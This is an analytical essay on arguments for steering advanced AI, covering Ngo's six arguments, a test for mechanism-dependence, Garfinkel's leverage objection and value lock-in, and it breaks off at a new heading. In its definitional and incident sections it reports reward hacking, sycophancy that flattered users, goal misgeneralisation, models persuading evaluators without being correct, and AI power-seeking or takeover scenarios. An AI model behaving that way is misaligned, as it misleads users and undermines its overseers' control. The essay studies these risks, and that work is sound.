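# Mechanism-independent and mechanism-specific arguments for steering advanced AI

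## Two kinds of argument for steering advanced AI

Steering advanced AI means deliberately trying to direct how people build and use it so that its effects fit human goals. Steering includes laws, treaties, safety research inside AI companies, and decisions not to build something. "Advanced AI" usually means systems that match or exceed humans across most intellectual work. The literature also uses the overlapping terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence. Some arguments for more steering rest on how powerful the technology will be and how much is at stake, while others rest on a particular way things could go wrong.

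The difference is easiest to see in two short arguments for the same conclusion. One starts from the size of the stakes:

1. Advanced AI will probably change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. People acting now can influence that change in a direction they can foresee.
3. Where people can influence a change that large, a serious effort to do so is worthwhile.

So people should make a serious effort to steer advanced AI. The other argument starts from a badly chosen reward:

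1. Developers shape an AI system's behaviour with rewards, and the rewards they choose only roughly match what they want.
2. A very capable system will find ways to score well that its developers never wanted, and some of those ways will do great harm.
3. A serious effort to steer would prevent much of that harm.

So, again, people should make a serious effort to steer advanced AI.

Reward problems might turn out to be easy to fix, for example if someone writes a program that finds every badly chosen reward before training starts. The argument from rewards would then lose its claim about harmful ways of scoring well, and its conclusion would no longer follow, though it might still be true. The argument from stakes would keep all its premises, because none of them is about rewards, but it could still be weakened indirectly. If choosing better rewards was the only useful thing anyone could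 think to do about advanced AI, and rewards then needed no attention, there would be less left to steer, and the premise about influence would lose some of its support.

To judge how realistic the supposition is, a reader needs to know roughly how today's models come to behave as they do.

### How a present-day model gets its behaviour

Engineers train a language model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and repeatedly adjust those strengths (the "weights") until the network does well on examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds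 of thousands of specialised chips. A language model's task at this stage is, roughly, to predict the text that comes next. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal about language and the world but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. According to OpenAI's outline, quoted in Willison (2025), the company first fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards or penalizes each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check on whether a proof or a piece of code is correct. Developers' goals affect this process only through the scores, which they hope will go up when the model does what they want.

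Sometimes it goes up for other reasons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more eager to please, and it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to an OpenAI passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

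Another case took longer to resolve. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models inserted goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward for good answers accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words from the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

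In both cases the repair was simple once the developers had found the fault, though in the goblin case finding it took longer than fixing it. This slightly supports the supposition that fixes are easy. But both incidents happened at one company and had symptoms any user could see, so they are weak evidence about rewards whose bad effects are harder to notice.

### What "misaligned" means

A system is misaligned when it has goals or behaviour that the people responsible for it did not intend and do not want. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), applies the word even to a chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. A model with a durable objective that is incompatible with human control is at the far end of the article's scale.

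Writers also disagree about whether misalignment is a property of goals or of behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define misaligned goals as those that are undesirable from a human point of view. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives, which would exclude the car wash. Bengio and colleagues add that whose intentions count depends on the context, and may be those of the developers, the users, a community or society as a whole.

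The disagreement that matters most for the arguments is about the degree of misalignment. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not in a way worth worrying about. An argument for catastrophe needs something far stronger, and he offers two candidates: a system might give the disempowerment of humanity much less weight than it should, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. Evidence of mild misalignment is abundant, as the goblins show, but inferring severe misalignment from it requires a separate argument. That step is easy to miss because the word "misaligned" covers both.

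Four more terms recur throughout the debate.

- *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system for proving theorems and a system for selling shoes would both do worse at their tasks if someone switched them off.
- *Specification error* is a gap between what designers want and what the stated objective or training reward asks for. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making the answers correct more often.
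- *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a reward or test without doing what the designers meant it to measure. Thorstad mentions an agent, with a reward for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, that learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.
- *Goal misgeneralisation* is learning a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one in new situations. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

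In practice, people use some of these terms interchangeably. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts specification gaming and even goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relations of reward hacking. The terms are worth keeping apart because the problems need different fixes. A specification error is a fault in the objective, and reward hacking is a system exploiting such a fault. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective has no fault. In the coin experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and trained it to do that, but their training cases never separated "get the coin" from "go to that spot". The imaginary program that finds every badly chosen reward would therefore not prevent goal misgeneralisation, so an argument for steering that rests on badly chosen rewards is different from one that rests on wrongly learned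 goals.

### Ngo's six arguments

Richard Ngo attended a conference on beneficial AGI in early 2019 and noticed how much the participants' reasons for caring about AI safety varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) sorted those reasons into six arguments, listed roughly from most specific and actionable to most general. He called them distinct in the sense that a person can believe any one without believing the others, but noted that they overlap and that he did not necessarily endorse them.

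1. *Maximisers are dangerous.* A superintelligent system will behave as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, that is, a numerical score for outcomes. Nobody can write down a function that captures human values, and a system that pushes hard on any other function will seize control as a means to its end, too fast for anyone to notice the problem and correct it.
2. *The target loading problem.* Even if people knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligent system to do, they do not know how to make one that actually tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, and humans ended up with goals very different from spreading their genes.
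3. *The prosaic alignment problem.* Developers may reach AGI without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence. The resulting systems soon become the dominant economic actors, competition punishes any company or country that slows down to align its systems better, and the systems' decisions become too complex for people to give feedback on.
4. *The human safety problem.* No human is safe in the sense that giving that person absolute power would lead to a good long-term future. It is therefore not enough to build an AI that works out and carries out the values of even a very altruistic person.
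5. *Misuse and vulnerabilities.* Catastrophe is possible even if AI always does its best to carry out people's intentions. Ngo's examples are new weapons, a totalitarian state with automated surveillance and enforcement, software bugs in projects on the scale of climate engineering, and attacks on critical infrastructure.
6. *Large impacts.* AGI will probably have a very large effect on the world, so finding out how to direct that effect could be very valuable. In the weak version the effect is at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution. In the strong version AGI makes humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and the more intelligent entities end up controlling the future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

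Ngo has since changed his mind about the division. He came to see maximisers, target loading, prosaic alignment and the claim about a second species as aspects of one core argument, and he no longer considers the human safety problem part of AI safety. The list is still useful as a record of how many different arguments people were making for the same conclusion.

Ngo was uneasy about that variety at the time. He wrote that more arguments usually make a conclusion more likely, but that weak ones are easy to make up, and that it is a warning sign of motivated thinking if a field keeps its conclusions while changing its reasons. This pattern can be called justification drift. He also offered a counterargument, an analogy he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a worried person could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction much larger than expected,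 or political destabilisation. Campaigners in the early 1940s might have disagreed with one another as much as AI safety researchers do, and their overall concern would still have been perfectly reasonable. The analogy shows that a danger can be real even when people disagree about the reasons for it, but it doesn't show that such disagreement is usually harmless, because it uses a case in which the danger proved to be real.

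He attributed part of the trouble to a lack of clarity about which assumptions the arguments share. A fairly mechanical test can help with at least that part.

### The removal test

An argument for steering advanced AI is mechanism-independent if its conclusion still follows without any of the premises that name a mechanism. A mechanism here is a causal process by which AI would come to cause harm or escape human direction. An argument is mechanism-specific if it fails when the mechanism it names does not operate, or operates only weakly.

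The test requires *C* to stay the same throughout. "Steering deserves a serious effort" and "steering is the most urgent task in the world" are different conclusions, and an argument may still support the first when it no longer supports the second. For example, Ngo concludes from large impacts that it could be valuable to investigate how to direct AI's effects. AI Impacts, a research group that has published a list of ten arguments about AI risk, uses large impacts to support the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. AI Impacts' conclusion is much harder to reach without saying how the harm would come about.

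Removing a premise is also different from denying it. The difference does not matter in a strictly deductive argument, where whatever follows from *P* alone follows whether *M* is true or false. But most arguments about AI are probabilistic, and learning that a mechanism is weak can lower confidence in the remaining premises. In the argument from stakes, for example, easy rewards removed some of the support for the premise about influence. So it is worth also applying the test to the reasons people give for each remaining premise. If the only evidence that AI will have lasting effects is a story about reward hacking, the argument still depends on a mechanism.

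The test's results for the 2019 list do not match Ngo's ordering. The maximiser argument fails without the claim about seizing control, target loading fails without the claim that systems will end up with unintended goals, and prosaic alignment fails without the process in which competition and complexity push people out of decision-making. The human safety and misuse arguments are towards the general end of the list, but they also fail without their mechanisms, because a mechanism can lie outside the machine. A dictator who uses AI for surveillance, for example, is part of a causal process by which AI causes harm, and an argument that starts from him depends on that process working.

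Only the weak version of large impacts clearly passes the test. Ben Garfinkel objects that a large effect gives no reason to act unless people can influence how it turns out, but answering him takes an extra premise about human influence, not an account of how things go wrong. The strong version is borderline. "The more intelligent entities end up in control" describes a causal process, though a very coarse one, and how detailed a process must be to count as a mechanism is partly a matter of judgement.

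### Three things that people call independence

People defend quite different arguments by saying that no particular story has to come true. This can be true of each argument, but in three different senses.

A mechanism-independent argument may be one that has no mechanism among its premises. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. ("Longtermist" refers to the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.) Its general argument is that transformative AI will plausibly arrive this century and that, if it does, it is probably one of the best chances to shape the long-term future for the better. The post contrasts this with a highly specific argument, which claims that one particular failure scenario is plausible and would destroy most of the value of the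 future. Expert disagreement about which scenarios are plausible weakens the specific argument but not the general one. According to the post, people sometimes treat that disagreement as if it counted against the whole case.

The remark may instead mean that any one of several mechanisms would be enough. This is a pooled argument that some failure out of many will occur. Ngo's entry on misuse is a small example, because ruling out weapons still leaves surveillance, bugs and attacks on infrastructure. Ruling out one mechanism only lowers the probability of the conclusion, but the argument fails if all of them are ruled out, so it is not mechanism-independent. How well it withstands an objection to any single mechanism also depends on whether the mechanisms are separate, which a long list does not guarantee. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that its ten arguments often do not point to independent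 scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some of them describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts.

The remark may instead mean that an argument assumes a motive in the AI system without specifying how that motive leads to the outcome. The first argument in the AI Impacts list has this form. Its premises are that humans will build systems that pursue goals on their own, that humans will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that competition and selection will favour highly competent systems, which gain the power to achieve their goals. The conclusion is that AI systems will mainly control the future and direct it against long-run human interests. The premises leave open whether a system gets its power by hacking, by persuasion or because people hand it over, so showing that an AI could never break out of a data centre would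 rule out only one route. But the argument would fail if ordinary training reliably produced goals compatible with human welfare. The premise about incompatible goals is a mechanism premise, and the removal test excludes it.

People can easily slip from one of these meanings to another in conversation. Someone may begin by saying "we do not need to know how it would happen", which is true of an argument that assumes a hostile or indifferent motive. They may then conclude "so it does not matter whether alignment turns out to be easy", which is true only of an argument that assumes no mechanism.

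### Independence from machine learning is something else

A claim can also be general in the sense that it does not depend on how anyone builds AI systems. Instrumental convergence is the standard example. Thorstad quotes a 2012 statement of it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The claim does not involve neural networks, training or rewards. If the industry gave up deep learning and built agents another way, the claim would be as plausible or implausible as before, and so would the theorems about power-seeking that some researchers have used to try to prove it.

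An argument from instrumental convergence still relies on a mechanism. It gets from "AI systems will have goals" to "people will lose control" through the step "AI systems will pursue power as a means", and the conclusion does not follow without that step. The step can be stronger or weaker, as Thorstad shows by separating three claims that Bostrom's sentence combines: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will actually pursue power, and that it will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A mechanism may therefore be available to agents of every design and still have little effect on what most of them do.

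The two kinds of generality combine freely:

| Argument for steering | Names a mechanism? | Depends on machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects will be very large, and people can influence them | No | No |
| The same argument, with a forecast of large effects that rests on the growth of today's trained models | No | Yes |
| Agents with almost any goal will pursue power as a means | Yes | No |
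| Trained systems learn goals that differ from the intended ones in new situations | Yes | Yes |

An argument that doesn't specify a mechanism can also depend on machine learning. *General vs specific arguments* cites a later report by Ngo, *AGI safety from first principles*, which argues that an AI takeover is plausible but doesn't choose among the many possible scenarios. Yet many of its arguments would not apply if the field moved away from machine learning.

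### What survives, and what can anyone test?

In the comments under *General vs specific arguments*, one reader agreed that the general argument is the most likely to be correct but pointed out that it gives little guidance on what to do. We can conclude that cutting emissions would help if we know that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, but not if we know only that human activity has probably messed up the climate. The same reader imagined a safety researcher, Alice, who persuades Bob that AGI will have a huge impact. Bob thinks of racial discrimination and military use, but Alice sets him to work on training AI systems from human feedback, which addresses a different concern from the ones her argument brought to mind. The reader compared this to a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends an easy claim and then behaves as if they had defended a harder one.

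The post's author largely accepted this and proposed using a general argument to decide whether AI deserves attention, then thinking carefully about what will actually go wrong and how to fix it. The proposal is sensible, but it relies heavily on the second stage, because a person who accepts the general argument and rejects every specific one has a reason to steer AI but doesn't know in which direction.

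We can therefore ask two questions about each argument. The first is whether it would still support steering if experience showed a given mechanism to be weak, or if developers learned to correct it easily. If it would, we also need to know how strong a conclusion it supports and which kinds of steering it favors. Counting the remaining arguments will not answer this, because arguments with different names can share a premise and fail together.

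The arguments also differ in whether anyone can check their predictions. A mechanism that operates in present-day systems should have effects there that people can look for. Thorstad informally tested GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model available. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence against the crudest picture of specification error, in which a machine takes a badly worded request literally. It is much weaker evidence about training on a faulty reward, because a model can describe good behaviour in conversation and still have learned different behaviour from its training. A better test would vary the reward and observe what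 the model does. It is harder to say what anyone could observe this year that would count against the claim that advanced AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution.

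## The argument from the size of AI's effects

The weak version of Ngo's argument from large impacts names no mechanism. With the extra premise about human influence, it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more.
2. That change could turn out in several ways, some much better than others.
3. The difference between a better and a worse outcome will last.
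4. People acting now can make a better outcome more likely, in a way they can foresee.
5. So steering advanced AI deserves serious effort.

The claim about the size of AI's effects has the simplest support. It seems possible in principle to build machines that can do any mental work people can do, and a world where machines did most of that work would be very different from ours. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the best-known objection to the argument, but he accepts this part of it.

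History gives some support to the claim that the change could turn out in several ways. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel links the industrial revolution to rising living standards and the spread of democracy. The shift from hunting and gathering to farming seems to have brought more hierarchy, slavery and disease, and lower living standards. But this only shows that the two transitions differed, and farming might have had much the same effects whatever anyone did.

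### Large effects do not imply leverage

Garfinkel criticised a shorter version of the argument in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. The shorter version's premises are that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will make the future very different, and that AI will probably change it more than other technologies will. Its conclusion is that working on AI gives people leverage over the future. Garfinkel finds the premises largely convincing but denies that the conclusion follows.

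People have leverage, in Garfinkel's sense, when something could go one way or another, would then stay that way far into the future, and would be good or bad in a way they can foresee. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all changed the world enormously, but it's hard to think of anything a person could have done early in their development that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. He imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants "this industry thing" to go well for people today. Even if the man knew how important industry would become, he would not know what to do about it.

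In the 2020 interview, Howie Lempel asked what such a person might have tried. Garfinkel suggested picking the country that would make the best leader and helping it get new technology sooner, or trying to speed up economic growth in general. He was not convinced by either. England became dominant by industrialising first, but its position had faded about 200 years later, and the institutions of the time may have been too hard for any one person or organisation to change.

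Lempel and Garfinkel also discussed a case where early action may have helped. In the 1970s, before genetic engineering had had large effects, scientists met to discuss its ethics and drew up codes of conduct. Lempel thought that some of the norms had survived, but that others were out of date and that the codes missed some experiments many people consider dangerous. So people can perhaps influence a technology a few decades ahead, but that is far short of the standard Garfinkel was applying.

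That standard matters a great deal because Garfinkel was speaking to people who care most about the far future. A reformer in 1780 who wanted to keep small children out of cotton mills had a clear aim, and success would have been good for those children whether or not it made any difference by 2000. The same is true of work on AI if the aim is for the next few decades to go well. Garfinkel's historical cases do not count against this more modest version of the argument, but it lacks the main reason for ranking AI above other problems, since plenty of other work also does good for decades.

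Leverage also affects how strong the conclusion can be. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) claims that AI will have a large effect compared with other developments, and infers that AI is more likely than they are to alter humanity's long-term course. It argues that larger developments are more worth influencing, other things being equal. They might not be equal, mainly because some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI "currently looks tractable to influence". It concludes that AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

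One objection listed in the same analysis is that ease of influence matters as much as size and should be estimated rather than treated as a yes-or-no question. The expected value of an effort is roughly Δ*p* × *D*, where *D* is how much better the good outcome is than the bad one and Δ*p* is how much the effort raises the chance of the good outcome. Suppose *D* is a thousand times larger for AI than for some other problem, but a year's work on AI raises the chance of the good outcome by only a ten-thousandth as much. The year's work on AI is then worth a tenth as much as a year's work on the other problem.

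AI Impacts adds that the size of an issue's effects is useful for dismissing trivial questions, such as which flavour of jam to buy, but is a poor guide for choosing between work on AI and work on better institutions, because both are vaguely big and one person's influence on either is tiny.

### A faster transition and a few powerful people

Ngo replies briefly to Garfinkel in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He guesses that AI will develop faster than industry did, so power would be more concentrated during the transition and the long-term effects would be easier to influence.

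The guess is plausible for people who can reach whoever holds the power. If five organisations make the decisions that matter, persuading one of them changes a lot. But most people cannot reach those organisations, and a faster transition also leaves less time to work out what to ask of them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the opposite argument to Ngo's: people need time to make choices that are better than random, so very rapid change could leave them with almost no meaningful control. The list also gives the counterargument that AI may speed up the ways people take part in decisions. A faster transition could make each decision matter more but also make it harder to decide well.

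How much influence people have also depends on the kind of transition. A participant in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of Ngo's later report, says that changing an AI system's goals would be hugely influential if there were a fast transition to that system being dominant, but that the result would be much harder to alter predictably if many generations of AI systems gradually became most of the economy. Garfinkel made a similar point when an audience member suggested that AI differs from steam engines because it solves problems by itself. He agreed that people might eventually hand over so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back, but he was not optimistic that work done today would have much control over the handover if it took a thousand years.

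Readers of Garfinkel's talk offered two further replies. One pointed out that people can build AI in many different ways, whereas a triangular wheel would never have worked, and that an early design might stay in use because it was hard to switch to a better one. This supports the claim that AI could turn out in several ways, but it doesn't show which designs would be better for people in the long run. Another reader said that AI differs from industry and farming because an AI accident might kill everyone. That would be a lasting difference, but the reply relies on a specific mechanism, which the argument from size was supposed to do without.

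### Lock-in

The fullest reply to Garfinkel is that AI itself could make outcomes last. He had considered this in 2018 and was doubtful. Some decisions, such as the design of the US constitution, have had effects for centuries, and the major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but such examples are rare. Ancient Egypt was a leading power for thousands of years, but its culture now has little influence. Garfinkel also thought it was hard to know what anyone should want to lock in. A feature of the world that looks good now might turn out badly if it stays fixed while everything else changes dramatically.

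Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that past societies changed because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, and subjects or soldiers rebelled. AGI could remove each of these causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

Their case has three parts: storing values, acting on them and surviving disruption. A computer can store a detailed account of someone's values, or a whole artificial mind that understands them, and keep copies in many places. If random damage strikes each copy independently, the chance that it alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Reliable computation is also feasible. Keeping the error rate constant expands a calculation of *w* steps to a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w*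 is huge.

An institution staffed by AI systems could then act on the stored values without relying on people who have other desires. Its working systems might change as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could start up an unchanged copy of the original system and ask for its judgement. If it had the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, it could also watch for rivals and suppress them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

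They are confident about storage and about surviving disruption, but less confident about aligning the AI systems and keeping them aligned. They claim only that all this is feasible. Perhaps hardly anyone would choose to build an institution that they could not later change. Or perhaps most people would end up with similar values after enough thought, in which case the long-run outcome would not depend much on what happens early on.

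Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, goes further and argues that lasting effects are fairly likely to arise soon. It responds to the view that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. These conditions are close to the premises about several outcomes, lasting difference and foreseeable influence.

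MacAskill thinks it misleading to infer future change from past change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He describes several ways in which society might settle:

- A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army.
- Rulers could live indefinitely or copy themselves. MacAskill imagines a Soviet Union in which a copy of Stalin filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the military.
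- People could choose the values of the beings they create, so that nobody ever wanted to rebel.
- Groups that settled different star systems could keep them indefinitely, if defending a star system proved much easier than attacking one.

No one would need all the tools at the start. A government that could hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely possible outcomes range from terrible to excellent, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. The figure is his own judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will happen.

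Others find this the weakest part of the case. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to an earlier version from MacAskill's 2022 book. He objects that some power with stable values would have to take over and impose its will everywhere forever, and that MacAskill offered only one scenario that could achieve this, a sudden leap in capability by one AI system. Hanson thinks such a leap is unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

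MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers Hanson, since easily defended star systems and treaties enforced by AI could keep things stable without a single ruler. But much of its case for how likely lock-in is rests on an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI drives extremely fast technological progress and a small lead becomes a decisive one. A reader who expects slow progress should therefore accept much less of MacAskill's conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument, and his *Weak point in "most important century"* describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

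None of this establishes what would be good to lock in. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have succeeded in shaping the far future, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce liberal institutions. But the founders could not have planned on AI, so even such a lasting effect would be poor evidence of foresight.

MacAskill has a better argument about foresight for people who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the far future. They already believe that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by people, so they cannot also say that nobody can tell good long-run futures from bad ones. He asks why they should have a view about AI rule but none about whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. One possible answer, which he accepts someone might give, is that the difference between AI and human rule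 is much starker. So we can probably tell whether a few extreme outcomes would be good or bad, but we should be less sure about the rest.

### Does lock-in bring a mechanism back?

The premise that the difference will last doesn't specify a mechanism, so the argument as written still passes the removal test. But people defend that premise by appealing to mechanisms such as AGI-enforced institutions or undying rulers. Without something of this kind, we are left with Garfinkel's historical record, in which almost nothing lasts. The far-future version of the argument therefore depends on some account of how AI would make arrangements permanent.

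Unlike reward hacking or instrumental convergence, lock-in could preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues mention democracy and basic rights as things people might want to make stable. Lock-in also doesn't depend on AI systems disobeying anyone. An AI that enforces a constitution for a million years has to be extremely well aligned with whoever wrote it, so solving alignment would make this kind of lock-in easier. If people never solve alignment but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI could end up ruling permanently. The claim about lasting effects could therefore be true whether alignment proves easy or hard, though for different reasons.

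But when what lasts is a dictatorship, lock-in is itself a mechanism. The far-future version of the argument therefore still depends on a mechanism, though not on any particular fault in AI systems. The version about the next few decades is closer to being mechanism-independent, because ordinary laws and institutions often last that long.

### How large are the effects so far?

The arguments above assume that AI's effects will be very large, but that claim is vague. AI Impacts points out that "AI" covers a large bundle of technologies, and that large bundles usually have large effects. Electricity production has an enormous effect compared with its stopping tomorrow, yet nobody concludes that power companies threaten human survival. It is also unclear what AI's effects are being compared with. They might be large compared with a world that has no AI, or with one that stays like the present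 forever, but neither world is likely to exist. And if tiny events can have huge consequences, as in the butterfly effect, then a large effect is no reason for special concern, since everyday actions can have large effects too.

These objections most weaken the short form of the argument in the *Ten arguments* list, which infers large risks from large effects. They weaken an argument about steering that compares AI with the industrial revolution less, because the comparison gives a rough idea of what to look for: very different work, much higher output and changed institutions. The comparison doesn't show how soon these changes would happen.

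Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as normal technology" is the most detailed case for expecting AI's effects to arrive slowly. Despite the name, they agree that the effects will be large. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan describes AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He disputes that the transformation will follow quickly once AI systems become capable enough.

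He divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations and industries reorganise. The last stage takes decades, and he thinks it has not really begun, even in software engineering, where people have taken up AI tools unusually fast. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the big steam engine with an electric generator and kept everything else, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power to wherever it was needed, which let them arrange the whole factory around the assembly line. Workers' training, hiring practices and labour law also had to change.

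Narayanan also offers evidence from current "agents", AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. His team tested agents built on models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team's measure of reliability includes whether an agent does the same thing each time, handles small changes, detects its own failures and fails in ways people can repair. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a business could use it for those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it far less useful.

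Employment has also held up better than many people expected. Narayanan says writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, and that AI is not reducing the work of deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. In every case of layoffs blamed on AI that he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. The number of translators has stayed about the same, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

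This is good evidence against the idea that AI replaces workers as soon as it can do their main task. It is much weaker evidence about the size of AI's effects, because a technology can transform an industry while employment in it grows. Narayanan himself estimates that software engineering jobs multiplied by something like 10,000 as successive tools made programmers far more productive. None of these findings measures AI's effect on national output or productivity, which a comparison with the industrial revolution would require. An observer in the early years of electric factories could easily have underestimated electricity, and if reorganisation around AI also takes decades, we should expect modest effects in 2026 even if the eventual effects are enormous.

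Narayanan accepts that his account could fail if AI systems began to improve themselves in a way that made the future unlike the past. He takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would transform society by itself, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. That is a strong reason to expect delays in medicine, but a weaker reason to expect them in work that people do entirely on computers.

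The normal-technology view therefore leaves the claim about size mostly intact but changes the prospects for influence. Slow change makes the concentration of power that Ngo describes less likely, so a few people are less likely to be able to settle the long-term outcome. But it also gives everyone else more time. As Garfinkel said in Lempel and colleagues, when change is gradual, people are more likely to see minor failures before major ones and to have institutions ready. Much of the useful steering would then happen outside the AI companies, just as, in Narayanan's example, it was not the electric utility's job to work out how to reorganise factories.

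### Attention without a direction

If all four premises are true, they would justify paying attention to AI, studying how it might turn out and looking for ways to make a good outcome more likely. Garfinkel drew roughly this conclusion. Despite his objections, he considered AI safety and governance more promising than most other ways of trying to improve the far future, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on them with very long-term effects in mind. That estimate is from 2018 and doesn't show how neglected the field is now. When asked which policies governments should adopt, he was reluctant to recommend anything substantial beyond building expertise and improving communication between government and industry.

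MacAskill makes stronger claims about the stakes but is similarly cautious about remedies. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which follows his account of lock-in, says the case for this kind of work depends on how compelling the concrete actions are. It describes its own proposals as potential actions that nobody has vetted deeply.

The same measure can look good or bad depending on what we expect to go wrong. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that better surveillance could help catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. They also warn that regimes could use new technology to entrench themselves for an extremely long time, and surveillance is an obvious tool for that. If the argument from size is right, decisions about AI-powered surveillance could matter a great deal. But the choice between expanding it and banning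 it depends on whether terrorists or governments are the greater danger, and the size of AI's effects doesn't settle that.

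## The argument from superior capability and power

The argument from size does not deal with who would be in charge once AI had changed the world. Another argument deals with that directly. Humans decide what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent, and AI systems may one day be as far ahead of humans. This is the strong version of Ngo's argument from large impacts, and people often call it the second species argument:

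1. Humans control the fate of other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI systems will probably become far more capable than humans.
3. So AI systems will control the future, unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

If the argument works, looking for that reliable way deserves serious effort.

### From Turing to Carlsmith

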